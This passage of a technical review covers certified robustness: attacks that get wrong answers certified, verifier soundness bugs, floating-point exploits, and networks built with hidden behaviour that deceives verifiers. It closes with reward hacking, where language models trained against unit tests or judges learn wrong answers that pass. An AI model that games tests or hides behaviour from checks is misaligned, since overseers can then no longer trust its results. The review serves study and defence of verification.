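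They also attacked networks trained with CROWN-IBP at a radius of 8/255. On natural images, the average error was 72.15% for nine small networks and 71.17% for eight larger ones, counting every image that got a wrong label or no certificate. On attack images, they counted an error for the attacker whenever the network gave the right label or no certificate. Those rates were 66.94% and 67.32%. So about 33% of the attack images got a certificate for a wrong class, while only 28–29% of natural images got one for the right class. (At 2/255 the paper contradicts itself. The text puts the attack's success at roughly 15%, but the table implies nearly 50%.)

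Each of these certificates correctly guarantees that every image within the radius of the altered picture gets the same answer. If the original picture also has a certificate, for the right class, the certified regions around the two pictures cannot overlap, because an image in both would need two answers. The attack therefore has to move the picture by at least the sum of the two radii. The certificate doesn't show whether the label is correct or whether somebody has tampered with the picture, which users may want to know.

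### Smaller changes, and images with no original

*Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attack can succeed with much smaller changes, which may be harder to see. Its attack, GhostCert, alters only the parts of a photograph that matter most to the classifier, and follows the outlines of objects. For one ImageNet picture with a certified radius of 0.40, Shadow Attack made a change of size 13.28 and got a wrong certificate with radius 1.14, while GhostCert made a change of size 4 and got one with radius 1.23. People who were shown pairs of attack images chose GhostCert's as the more natural one 58–74% of the time, depending on the size of the change, though the test used only about ten pairs at each size.

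A change of 4 is still ten times the certified radius of the original. It can look small because an ImageNet picture has about 150,000 colour values. Even Shadow Attack's change of 13.28 would shift each value by only about nine brightness steps if it were spread evenly.

GhostCert also worked against DensePure, which uses an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification. Success rates ranged from about 30% to 100%, depending on the size of the change to the image. These rates overstate how often the attack got a false label certified, because the paper's appendix counts every image that the classifier no longer certifies as its original class, including those on which it declines to answer. In a separate test where the attacker had to reach one particular class, the classifier declined to answer on up to 84% of GhostCert's images. Making a system refuse to answer can be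 a useful attack too, but the certificate has then worked as intended by flagging a doubtful input.

An attacker doesn't need to start from an existing image. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes an attack that generated handwritten digits from scratch and kept those that a certified classifier got wrong. People then judged which digit each image showed. The stronger of the two classifiers attacked had certificates for 94.2% of the test digits at a radius of 0.1, but a newly generated digit can lie outside all of these certified regions.

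An attacker can use a certificate to measure the quality of an attack. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) scores an attack on a smoothed classifier by the certified radius around the altered image. With a larger radius, the image can be altered further in more ways and still be misclassified.

### When the right answer changes

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) attacked certified networks by looking for changes inside the certified region that turn a picture of one digit into a picture of another. A certified network must keep its original answer, which is now wrong. They call such an image an invariance adversarial example.

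For each of 100 test digits, a program searched the training images for the most similar digit of another class, after slight rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit towards it as far as the radius allowed. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same limit. Then 40 people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a label that differed from the original. The success rates were:

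| Largest change per pixel | Automated attack | By hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

The human labellers all agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits, so the relabelling wasn't due to careless work.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a classifier that Zhang and colleagues had trained, with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. It kept the original label on 96% of the automated examples at that radius, roughly as certified. But its labels matched the human labels on only 63% of them, and on 12% of the hand-made ones, which is about as good as guessing.

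As with Shadow Attack, the certificates are true, but the specification is wrong. It requires the network to give the original label to every image in the region, including some that show a different digit. Better training or a better verifier would only enforce these wrong labels more reliably.

### Why a larger radius can make this worse

At a radius of 0.4, an attacker can darken a white stroke from 1 to 0.6 and brighten the black background from 0 to 0.4, so the original strokes are only slightly brighter than any the attacker adds. At 0.5, a uniform grey image lies in the region around every digit. A network can give that image only one answer, so it cannot be certifiably correct on digits from two different classes. A report of high certified accuracy at 0.5 would therefore contain an error.

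Tramèr and colleagues generalise this. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a different true label. If the certified radius is larger than ε*, the network must be wrong somewhere within that radius. If the radius is smaller, the network may still react to larger changes that a person would consider harmless. Setting the radius to exactly ε* doesn't solve the second problem, because pixel distance doesn't match human judgement. Covering part of a bird with a pineapple can be a smaller change in pixel distance than adding faint noise to the whole photograph.

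Training for robustness at one radius also affects behaviour at larger ones. When Tramèr and colleagues trained networks with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4, those trained at larger radii agreed less often with people on the successful invariance examples. Even a network trained at 0.2 did worse than an ordinary network on examples at 0.3. The ordinary network itself agreed with people on only 33% of the successful examples at 0.3 and 51% at 0.4.

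Such networks probably do well on normal test images because the dataset is unusually tidy. In these digits, for example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8, and small changes to each pixel hardly affect that number. A network can use such clues to be both accurate and provably robust on the test set, although brightness isn't what makes a digit an 8. Training on rotated and shifted digits made the networks agree with people more often, but at large radii they still did worse than the ordinary network.

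The standard digit benchmark uses a radius of 0.3. At that radius, people gave 26% of the hand-made examples a different label. So for perhaps a quarter of the digits, the region within that radius contains an image on which the certified answer is wrong. The problem seems smaller for photographs. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people on CIFAR-10, while certified training usually aims for 2/255 or 8/255. If certified training reaches much larger radii, researchers will have to check whether the labels still hold.

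### Other distances, rotations and bad weather

A certificate for one kind of distance gives little protection under another. On CIFAR-10, a certificate for changes of up to 2/255 per value guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.008, because changing a single value by 3/255 already leaves the certified region. Conversely, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 allows every value of a CIFAR-10 picture to change by about 2.3/255 at once. For a 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet picture, the same radius allows only about 0.33/255 per value.

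Pixel certificates rarely cover rotations and shifts either, though a network with such a certificate may be robust to them anyway. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* cites findings that robustness to small pixel changes can improve robustness to other changes, but Tramèr and colleagues cite cases where it reduced robustness to other small perturbations. A user would have to test robustness to these other changes separately.

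In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) tested smoothed CIFAR-10 classifiers on pictures with 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity. They measured the average certified radius, counting wrong answers as zero. The radius held up fairly well under fine-grained damage such as noise and pixelation, but fell by up to 54% under smooth, large-scale changes such as fog, frost and altered contrast. The pictures were still recognisable, since uncertified networks trained to handle such damage classified them with high accuracy. Smoothed classifiers train on fine-grained noise, which probably explains the pattern. CTBENCH's digit networks, which were not smoothed, showed a similar pattern.

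This result doesn't contradict any certificate, because Sun and colleagues computed a new one for each damaged picture. The average radius could have fallen because correct answers had smaller radii, which would fairly warn a user that the network was less confident, or because more certified answers were wrong, which would give no warning. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases. Training on pictures with a wider mix of smooth and fine-grained changes raised the average radius on the damaged CIFAR-10 pictures by 18.3% compared with other training methods.

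### Certificates as a map for attackers

An attacker can also use a certified radius to narrow the search for adversarial examples. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses certificates in two ways. While the image still has its original class, the attack jumps just beyond the certified radius, since there can be no counterexample inside it. Once it finds an image with a wrong class, it uses that image's own certificate to determine how far it can move back towards the original without losing the wrong class.

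Suppose the answer changes at a distance of 1 from the original input, and the certified radius is always 80% of the true distance to that boundary. The radius at the original is 0.8, and the attack jumps to 0.88. The radius there is only about 0.1, so the attack takes the minimum step of 0.2 and lands at 1.08, where the class is wrong. The certified radius at 1.08 is 0.064, so the attack can move back to about 1.02 without leaving the wrong class, which gives it a nearly minimal change after three moves.

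The table compares this attack with PGD on smoothed classifiers at σ = 0.5. The last column shows how far the successful changes went beyond the original image's certified radius:

| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median size of change | Beyond certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Certificate-aware | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
| Digits | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certificate-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
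| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| ImageNet | Certificate-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |

Using the certificates made the attack's changes 7–10% smaller on digits and CIFAR-10, with almost the same success rate. Some of the much larger improvement on ImageNet may come from succeeding on easier images, because the new attack failed more often there and sizes were measured only for successful attacks. The attack was about four times as fast as PGD on CIFAR-10. It also beat PGD on a small digit network certified with IBP, though Cullen and colleagues didn't fully tune either attack in that test.

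They stress that the certificates remain valid, and every change in the table had to go beyond the certified radius. They advise keeping the certificates secret, along with the vote shares, because an attacker who knows σ can easily work out the radius from those shares. Secrecy would help against an attacker who can only send images to the system and read the replies. But an attacker with a copy of the network can compute the certificates, and most of the attacks described here assume such a copy.

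### Is a defence broken if its theorem holds?

Defenders can reply that nobody has broken the theorem. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (2021) calls a sound certification algorithm "unassailable", because no attack can change an answer that the algorithm has correctly proved fixed. The attackers don't dispute this, although both of their papers speak of breaking certified defences. Ghiasi and colleagues describe the certificate on their altered images as "still technically correct", and Tramèr and colleagues accept that the proof behind the digit classifier is right.

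The disagreement is about whether a defence is just the theorem or also includes what people rely on it for. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* defends certification. It distinguishes between using certification in training, evaluation and deployment, and states theorems for evaluation and deployment. Those theorems' assumptions show where each attack applies.

Researchers certify a network on labelled test images. By theorem, its accuracy under any attack limited to ε cannot fall below the certified accuracy, apart from sampling error. Shadow Attack doesn't contradict this because it exceeds the limit. But the theorem also assumes that the true label never changes within ε of a natural image. Tramèr and colleagues showed that this assumption fails for digits when ε is 0.4, and for a sizeable minority of them when ε is 0.3. The 87% therefore correctly measures how often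 the network's answer matches the original label and stays fixed, but accuracy under attack, as a person would judge it, could be lower.

In deployment, the system computes a certificate for each new image and refuses to answer without one. If an altered image has a certificate and lies within ε of the original, both must get the same answer. A certificate therefore rules out adversarial examples only when the attacker stays within ε, and someone sending a file to a classifier usually has no reason to. When Shadow Attack or GhostCert succeeds, the altered image gets a certificate for a wrong answer, and the system accepts it.

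In training, the bound mainly shapes the network and need not serve as a guarantee about new images. The attacks matter less here, except that training at too large a radius can make a network insensitive to important differences between images.

The attacks seem to show that certificates can't be relied on to indicate that a label is correct, or certified accuracy to measure true accuracy at large radii. They did not disprove the claim that small changes to an input cannot alter the answer. That claim is most useful when the limit on the change does not depend on an attacker's choice, as with a camera whose sensor noise has a known maximum.

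### Can a better specification close the gap?

One approach is to describe harmless changes directly. Rotating a picture by five degrees changes thousands of pixel values, but a single number, the angle, describes the change. A verifier can then try to prove that the answer stays the same for every angle up to a limit. *GSmooth* (2022) extends randomised smoothing to transformations such as blurring by adding random noise to the transformation as well. Its smoothed classifiers were always at least as accurate under attack as their certificates guaranteed, and the method improved accuracy on most of the common kinds of image damage tested.

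Sun and colleagues point out that this helps only with changes that somebody has thought of and described. Separate certificates for rotation and for small pixel changes also don't cover a picture with both. Tramèr and colleagues trained digit networks against the two together and found that training became harder as the pixel radius grew. Some of that difficulty is desirable, because at a large radius the combined specification includes images that people would label differently.

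A more ambitious specification would cover every change that preserves a picture's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues prove that defining such a specification is as hard as the original classification problem. If we had a distance measure that always placed two pictures of the same class closer together than two pictures of different classes, we could classify a new picture perfectly by matching it to the nearest of one labelled example per class. We wouldn't need the network. A second network could estimate the distance, but *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* warns that an attacker could fool both networks at once.

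Both papers therefore agree that a complete specification of visual similarity is out of reach. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that aiming for robustness within a pixel distance may be futile as a way to achieve general robustness. But the defenders treat it as a minimum requirement that other guarantees can build on, and their argument is stronger at small radii. As the radius grows, someone has to check that the label still fits the images near its edge.

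## Can the verifier itself be wrong, and would training find out?

A verifier is a program and may contain bugs, so it can issue a false certificate. This differs from the attacks on certified defences, which left every certificate true, even where it guaranteed the wrong property. In the 2023 verification competition, the tool Marabou reported proofs for every task in a set based on vision transformers, a type of image network. No other tool found a counterexample to any of them. The proofs later turned out to be unsound because of a problem in how Marabou used an outside solver.

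Zhou and colleagues explain that such errors are hard to notice because the usual way to test a verifier is to compare it with others. If one tool proves a property that the others can neither prove nor refute, nobody knows the right answer. New verifiers are supposed to make progress on exactly these properties.

### Testing verifiers on known failures

SoundnessBench avoids this problem by using networks with known counterexamples. Its 26 small networks assign random lists of 10, 25 or 75 numbers to one of two classes. For each network, Zhou and colleagues chose ten inputs and a point near each one where the network should give the wrong answer. They then trained the network to fail at those points and to resist PGD attacks everywhere else nearby.

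These two goals conflict, and a standard form of adversarial training left no hidden counterexamples in their tests. They got good results only by training on the attack inputs from the last 100 to 300 epochs together. They then attacked every region with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 1,000 random starts and 5,000 steps, and discarded any region where an attack succeeded, which left 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. The failures are extremely small. In one network with a radius of 0.5, moving a planted point by an average of 0.00026 was enough to restore the right answer.

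Any proof that a verifier reports for one of the 206 regions is false. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers with a limit of 100 seconds per region, and three of them gave false proofs. The table shows every setting where this happened. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each ran twice, first splitting problems on neurons and then on inputs.

| Network | Regions | α,β-CROWN, neurons | α,β-CROWN, inputs | NeuralSAT, neurons | NeuralSAT, inputs | Marabou 2023 |
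|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 1 | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 1 (100%) | 0 |
| Average pooling, 25 inputs, radius 0.5 | 9 | 9 (100%) | 6 (67%) | 9 (100%) | 3 (33%) | 0 |
| Tanh, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (100%) |
| Vision transformer, 25 inputs, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 (90%) |
| Vision transformer, 75 inputs, radius 0.2 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 (100%) |

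The 100% in the first row means little because it covers a single region. Some of the zeros are also uninformative, because a verifier that can't prove anything can't give a false proof. Each network came with ten ordinary inputs that had no planted counterexample, and α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT could not prove anything about these for the tanh networks or the transformers. PyRAT (the fourth verifier) and a 2024 version of Marabou gave no false proofs, but neither supported the transformers or proved anything about the average-pooling networks.

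### One fault in two verifiers

An average-pooling layer slides a window over its input and replaces the values in the window with their average. For a row of four values, a window of two that moves two places at a time gives two averages. If it moves one place at a time, it gives three, and the windows overlap.

Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT computed their bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the window always moved by its own width. For networks where this wasn't true, it returned wrong bounds without warning. Zhou and colleagues found the fault through the planted counterexamples, and the library's developers have since fixed it. The cause of Marabou's false proofs is still unknown, although its developers suspect a problem with Gurobi, a commercial solver it uses.

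NeuralSAT's agreement with α,β-CROWN on the average-pooling networks was not independent evidence, since both tools' results came from the same faulty code. Both reported proofs for 75% of the ordinary inputs when splitting on neurons and 70% when splitting on inputs. Zhou and colleagues consider these proofs probably unsound as well.

Passing SoundnessBench doesn't show that a verifier is free of serious bugs. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT in two ways and ran them on four of the networks. The first bug shrank the input region and the bounds on hidden neurons, and it produced no false proofs until the shrinkage reached between 26% and 50%, depending on the network. The second randomly discarded some of the smaller problems that branch and bound creates. The benchmark exposed it only when at least 38% of them were discarded. The likely reason is that these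 networks are hard to verify, so even a broken verifier often runs out of time before it can report a proof.

### Proofs about real numbers, networks that round

A verifier can also be wrong when its code does exactly what its designers intended. Most proofs concern a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant binary digits. Single precision keeps 24 and double precision keeps 53. Szász and colleagues illustrate the difference with the sum

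2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴.

In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0. The next number the format can store after 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, is 16,777,218, so adding 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Double precision gives the correct result, 1. The order of the terms also matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 is 1 in both formats. A neural network adds up long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on the processor, the software and how many images the network handles at once. On some systems the order changes from run to run.

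In an ordinary network the resulting errors are tiny, so they can change the answer only when two scores are almost equal. To find such cases, Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, trained a digit network and a CIFAR-10 network with PGD and the stability penalty described earlier. They darkened each picture until MIPVerify, a complete verifier, could only just prove it robust, then searched near the worst point in the region for an image that the actual program got wrong.

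They tried this on 32 pictures from each dataset, with five standard programs for computing the network's convolution layers. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found a counterexample to a property MIPVerify had proved. The program with the largest rounding errors, which uses a shortcut to save time, accounted for 32 of the 82.

A looser verifier was safer in this test. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original digits but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to prove anything so close to the limit. Loose bounds aren't reliable protection, though, because Jia and Rinard also designed a network for which CROWN gave a false proof.

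The verifier's own calculations can round in the wrong direction too. Suppose a computer keeps only three decimal places, and the true distance from an input to the nearest point with a different answer is 2/3. The computer reports a certified radius of 0.667, so a change of 0.6668 lies inside this radius but can alter the answer. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, found real cases of this by searching many neighbouring floating-point values near the edge of the certified region. They found such changes for over 50% of inputs to random linear classifiers, up to 23% for linear digit classifiers and up to 15% for a digit network.

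Those rates somewhat overstate the attack's success, because Jin and colleagues measured the size of each change in ordinary floating point, which can also round down. When they used a guaranteed upper limit on the size, success rates were lower but still above zero. They warn against just subtracting a small amount from the certified radius, because the error depends on the data and the model. The attack sometimes worked even after they reduced the radius by 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic that always rounds outwards, so that the computed range is certain to contain the exact value.

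Most of these counterexamples wouldn't matter to a user. If a change falls inside the certified radius only by a difference in the 13th decimal place, the network is still robust at almost the promised distance. Larger errors are a concern when somebody designs a network to produce them.

### Networks designed to deceive a verifier

Zombori and colleagues were the first to fool a verifier with behaviour hidden in a network. Their network caused numerical errors in the verifier's solver, so the verifier certified it as robust when it wasn't. Szász and colleagues describe this work and repeat the test. Of the eight verifier set-ups on which they completed it, three missed the hidden behaviour. All three relied on numerical optimisation, while methods that only propagate bounds caught it.

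Szász and colleagues then made networks that mislead those methods too. The networks' outputs depend on the computing environment, so even a perfect proof about the version with real numbers doesn't establish how they behave in use. One digit classifier was 98.11% accurate in double precision and 0.11% in single precision, with the same weights. Another was 0.11% accurate when a graphics processor handled one image at a time and 98.11% accurate when it handled ten.

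The study tested eight verifiers in ten set-ups on four kinds of hidden behaviour. Every set-up detected the easiest kind, which included the network that was sensitive to the number of images, and every set-up missed the two hardest. One of those two did not become active in any of the eight environments tested, so missing it may matter less in practice. The other was the classifier that fails when the precision changes, a common change when moving a network to different hardware.

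Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds cover the deployed network if the verifier adds numbers in the same fixed order as the deployed program and accounts for that program's precision and rounding. They know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary, and they suspect that the order with the worst result is too hard to compute in general.

All of these methods require an attacker to control the weights, so they are a risk for a company that accepts a network from an outside supplier because it passed verification. A company that trains its own network needs to know whether large rounding errors can arise without an attacker.

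### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, compared ordinary networks with manipulated ones. The certificates in this comparison use a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the margin can change as the input moves. An input is robust if

margin > L·ε,

where ε is now an ℓ2 distance. With a margin of 2 and L = 5, for example, the network is robust at a radius of 0.3, because the margin can fall by at most 1.5.

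This check is simple enough that Tobler and colleagues could write a certifier and prove the program correct. The certifier calculates with exact fractions, so it makes no rounding errors of its own. But the network still rounds, and Murray found false certificates for all three networks they had used. For the ordinary networks, these occurred only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, Murray searched for normal 8-bit images that contradicted a certificate for a test image and found none.

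Murray then altered the weights to make the rounding errors about a million times larger. Each network lost less than two percentage points of accuracy, and the certifier still approved most of the digit images, but some of its certificates at the standard radii were now false. Murray's new method adds a term to the check:

margin > L·ε + E,

where E limits how far rounding can move the margin anywhere in the region. A larger L would not solve the problem. When two inputs are almost identical, L times their distance is close to zero, but rounding can still change the output by a fixed amount.

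The table gives Murray's results in single precision. The last three rows are for the ordinary networks.

| | Digits | Clothing pictures | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ℓ2 radius | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| False certificates found, ordinary network | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False certificates found, manipulated network | 24 (0.25%) | 204 (2.5%) | 370 (7.9%) |
| Certified accuracy, ignoring rounding | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
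| Certified accuracy, worst-case E | 95.17% | 78.47% | 16.96% |
| Certified accuracy, E from measurements | 95.31% | 79.08% | 27.52% |

The percentages in the third row are shares of the certified test images. The new certifier rejected every certificate for which the searches had found a counterexample, and it certified nothing for the manipulated networks at the standard radii.

Allowing for rounding error lowers certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10, where it falls by more than half. CIFAR-10 images have many input values, and the worst-case limit on rounding error grows with input size. Running the network in double precision before deployment and measuring its values gives a smaller limit E, which recovers more than half of the lost accuracy. If the deployed network itself runs in double precision, no accuracy is lost. In 16-bit precision, however, the method can't certify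 any inputs.

According to Murray, most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, still assume exact real arithmetic. The certified accuracies they produce are therefore not strictly guarantees about the deployed network, though the results for ordinary networks suggest that very few of the certificates are false.

### Incorrect results in the 2026 competition

The verification competition has had to decide how to treat rounding because it affects scoring. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly violated the input limits. One tool could then correctly prove a property while another "refuted" it with an input just outside those limits, and both answers could count as correct.

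Ladner and colleagues describe stricter rules for 2026. The input must lie exactly inside the region, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software. Suppose that a counterexample needs a margin of zero or less:

- If the margin is −0.00005, the counterexample is valid, and any tool that claimed to have proved the property is penalised.
- If the margin is 0.00005, it is close enough that the tool reporting it still gets full points, but other tools lose nothing.
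- If the margin is 0.001, it is outside the tolerance of 0.0001, and the answer counts as incorrect.

The organisers accept that this is a compromise, since even their reference run rounds its results.

The table shows some of the results for the main part of the competition, which had 3,373 tasks:

| Tool | Tasks solved | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
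| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

The last column counts both false proofs and cases where a tool reported a violated property without supplying a counterexample. The organisers don't report the two separately, so NeuralSAT's 94 could be mostly one or mostly the other. Agate's developer attributes part of its poor result to a late bug that corrupted the counterexamples it wrote out.

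The column may also leave out many false proofs. The organisers normally don't know the right answer, so they can identify a false proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. This could miss many errors by a tool like SobolBox, which samples and searches for the highest and lowest outputs and reports that a property holds if all the outputs it found are acceptable. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still credited it with 204 of them, and it had only two incorrect results or missing counterexamples in total. Most of the 204 properties may well be true, but SobolBox didn't prove any of them.

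The choice of tasks also affects the chance of catching a false proof. The vision-transformer tasks exclude most images on which an attack had succeeded, which left few known counterexamples to test the verifiers. The CIFAR-100 tasks deliberately include such images, about 18% of the total. The competition also had 60 tasks in the style of SoundnessBench and 100 built from logic puzzles with known answers. The organisers say they will explore using known answers for scoring.

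### Would ordinary training exploit a fault?

Certified training doesn't set out to deceive a verifier, but it changes the weights in whatever way improves the verifier's bound. If a fault makes some weights look safer than they are, training can move the network towards them. For example, suppose the margin near a training image is

m = 0.5 + a·d₁ + b·d₂,

where d₁ and d₂ are changes to two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The two inputs carry the same information, so the network fits the data equally well with any a and b that add up to 1.5. If neither weight is negative, the true worst margin is 0.5 − a − b = −1, however the total is divided.

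Suppose a bug makes the verifier ignore the second input, so its bound is 0.5 − a. If a and b both start at 0.75, the bound is −0.25 and the proof fails. Training then lowers a and raises b. When a reaches 0, the bound is 0.5 and the verifier reports a proof, but the true worst margin is still −1. The network now relies entirely on the input that the verifier ignores, although nobody intended this. A similar failure happens in practice in catastrophic overfitting, where the faulty checker is an attack.

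Whether this happens with a real fault depends on how the fault affects the bound. When a verifier ignores rounding, its bound stays the same however large the network's rounding errors are, so training gains nothing by increasing them, but the bound doesn't keep them small either. The best available evidence comes from Murray's ordinary networks. They were trained with globally robust training, which puts a Lipschitz bound that ignores rounding into the loss, and their rounding errors stayed tiny. The test was small, with only three networks, and its search could have missed some false certificates.

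The pooling fault differs from the others because training changes a network's weights but can't add a layer. But researchers choose the layers, and they may prefer a design because it verifies well. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 75% of the ordinary inputs in SoundnessBench with average pooling, compared with 17.5–45% for the other convolutional ReLU networks. A researcher comparing these figures might have chosen average pooling because of the bug.

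The counterexample loop has a similar weakness, since it stops at the first network that the verifier passes. Suppose every network in the loop violates the specification, and the verifier wrongly passes 1% of them at random. One of the earlier household-robot runs needed 65 rounds, and over that many rounds the chance of a false pass is about 48%. Real bugs are rarely random, so the chance could be much higher or lower, but a long loop leaves many chances for even a rare fault to occur.

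None of these studies trained networks against a verifier with a known fault and then checked them with a correct one. How readily ordinary training would exploit such a fault is still unknown. The experiment looks practical, since Zhou and colleagues have already made faulty versions of two verifiers and the old pooling bug is well understood.

### Checking the verifier's answers

One remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate, simpler program can check it. For the earlier toy margin m = 0.75 + ReLU(x) − x, the proof could list two cases, x at most 0 and x at least 0, with a lower bound on m in each. The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole region and that each bound is correct. It doesn't need to reproduce how the verifier chose the cases, which is where most of the complicated code is. It would also detect even one missing case, while SoundnessBench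 detected discarded cases only when there were a great many.

Zhou and colleagues note that current methods for producing such proofs work only with particular verifiers, so they can't be used to test most others. Even if every verifier produced proofs, a proof about exact real numbers wouldn't cover rounding in the deployed network. The proof checker could also contain errors, as even established proof assistants sometimes do.

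Another remedy is to prove that the certifier is correct, as Tobler and colleagues did. Their program used exact fractions and took tens of hours to compute the constants for the CIFAR-10 network. Murray computes them in 19.5 seconds in double precision, with a proven limit on the rounding error. A proof assistant has checked Murray's theory, but the results came from a separate Python certifier that has no such proof. Murray tested this certifier by reproducing the outputs of Tobler and colleagues' certifier.

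Certifiers this simple also leave more cases undecided. Even ignoring rounding, Murray's certifies only 46.12% of the CIFAR-10 test images, including those the network misclassifies. Attacks find counterexamples for at least 33.4%, which leaves about a fifth undecided.

Changing the network can remove the rounding problem. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and activations to multiples of fixed step sizes, large enough that every computer rounds to the same result. The verifier and the deployed network would agree exactly. But researchers know much less about training such networks to be robust.

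The most practical precaution for certified training is to certify the finished network with a separate tool that shares no bound-computing code with the training loss. If the training loss and the final verifier both use auto_LiRPA, for example, a fault in that library can distort training and then go undetected during verification. Independent verifiers may be getting easier to write. Two developers built Vibecheck in two months, mainly with an AI coding tool, and it came second in the 2026 competition with no incorrect results. However, the earlier comparisons of certificates showed that a second verifier may fail to confirm a true result.

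A test that needs much less computation is to run the network on sample inputs and check that every output lies within the verifier's bounds. ACT, another tool in the 2026 competition, does this to detect errors in verifiers. In the example with two inputs, the faulty verifier reports that the margin is at least 0.5. Running the trained network once with d₂ = −1 gives a margin of −1, which exposes the fault. The same test could run throughout training, although random samples would almost certainly miss failures as small as those in SoundnessBench.

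## What happens when language models are trained against tests and proof checkers?

Checkers now also shape the training of language models. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits the recent progress of reasoning models to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores the model's answers and the score updates the model. One round goes as follows:

1. The model receives a problem and writes several answers, which differ because it chooses its words partly at random.
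2. A checker scores each answer, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. It might compare a final number with the known solution, run a program on tests, or check a formal proof.
3. The training program adjusts the weights so that answers scoring above the average for that problem become more likely, and the others less likely.

In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write proofs this way, with 32 attempts at each of 256 problems per round. If four of the 32 attempts pass, the average score is 0.125, so each passing proof is 0.875 above average and each failing one is 0.125 below. If all 32 pass or all 32 fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. Ren and colleagues therefore chose problems that were difficult but solvable for the model.

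A pass covers less in RLVR than in certified training. A certified bound limits a network's behaviour on every input in a region, whereas the checker in RLVR tests one answer to one problem. Even a faultless proof checker therefore guarantees nothing about the model's next proof. This matters less if people also run the checker on each new proof and discard those that fail, but they still need a pass to mean that the answer is right.

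### Wrong answers that pass

Unit tests run a program on a fixed list of cases. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the absolute value of a number, and the tests try 3, 0 and −2. A program that returns 2 for −2 and otherwise returns its input unchanged passes all three tests but is wrong for every other negative number.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training with rewards, recommends tests over a learned judge wherever a task allows them. A test gives the same program the same score every time, and flattering language does not affect that score. However, a wrong program that passes once will pass every time, so training can keep reinforcing it.

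It might seem that training would at least reinforce right answers just as much. Suppose a model gives right answers 10% of the time, wrong answers that pass 60% of the time, and wrong answers that fail 30% of the time. Behind each kind of answer is an internal score, and its probability is proportional to e raised to that score. In the simplest version of the method, each update changes the internal score by

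learning rate × probability × (reward − average reward).

The average reward is 0.7. With a learning rate of 1, the right answers gain 0.03, the wrong answers that pass gain 0.18, and the wrong answers that fail lose 0.21. After ten updates, the pass rate rises from 70% to 95%, but the share of right answers falls from 10% to 6%. If the model starts with 60% right answers and 10% wrong answers that pass, the same updates raise the share of right answers to 88%. The damage from a blind spot therefore depends heavily on how often the model already produces wrong answers that pass.

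*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) derives mathematical conditions under which training against an imperfect verifier that stays fixed during training raises the reward while correctness falls. The same happened in its experiment with a language model, until a correction to the training reversed the trend. Raising the reward without doing the intended task better is called reward hacking. The paper mentions earlier reports of it in tasks where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Like unit tests, these examples cover only finitely many cases.

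### Rules and learned judges

A learned judge is a language model that decides whether an answer is acceptable. It can recognise right answers that a simple program would reject, but irrelevant wording can mislead it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of checker in mathematics.

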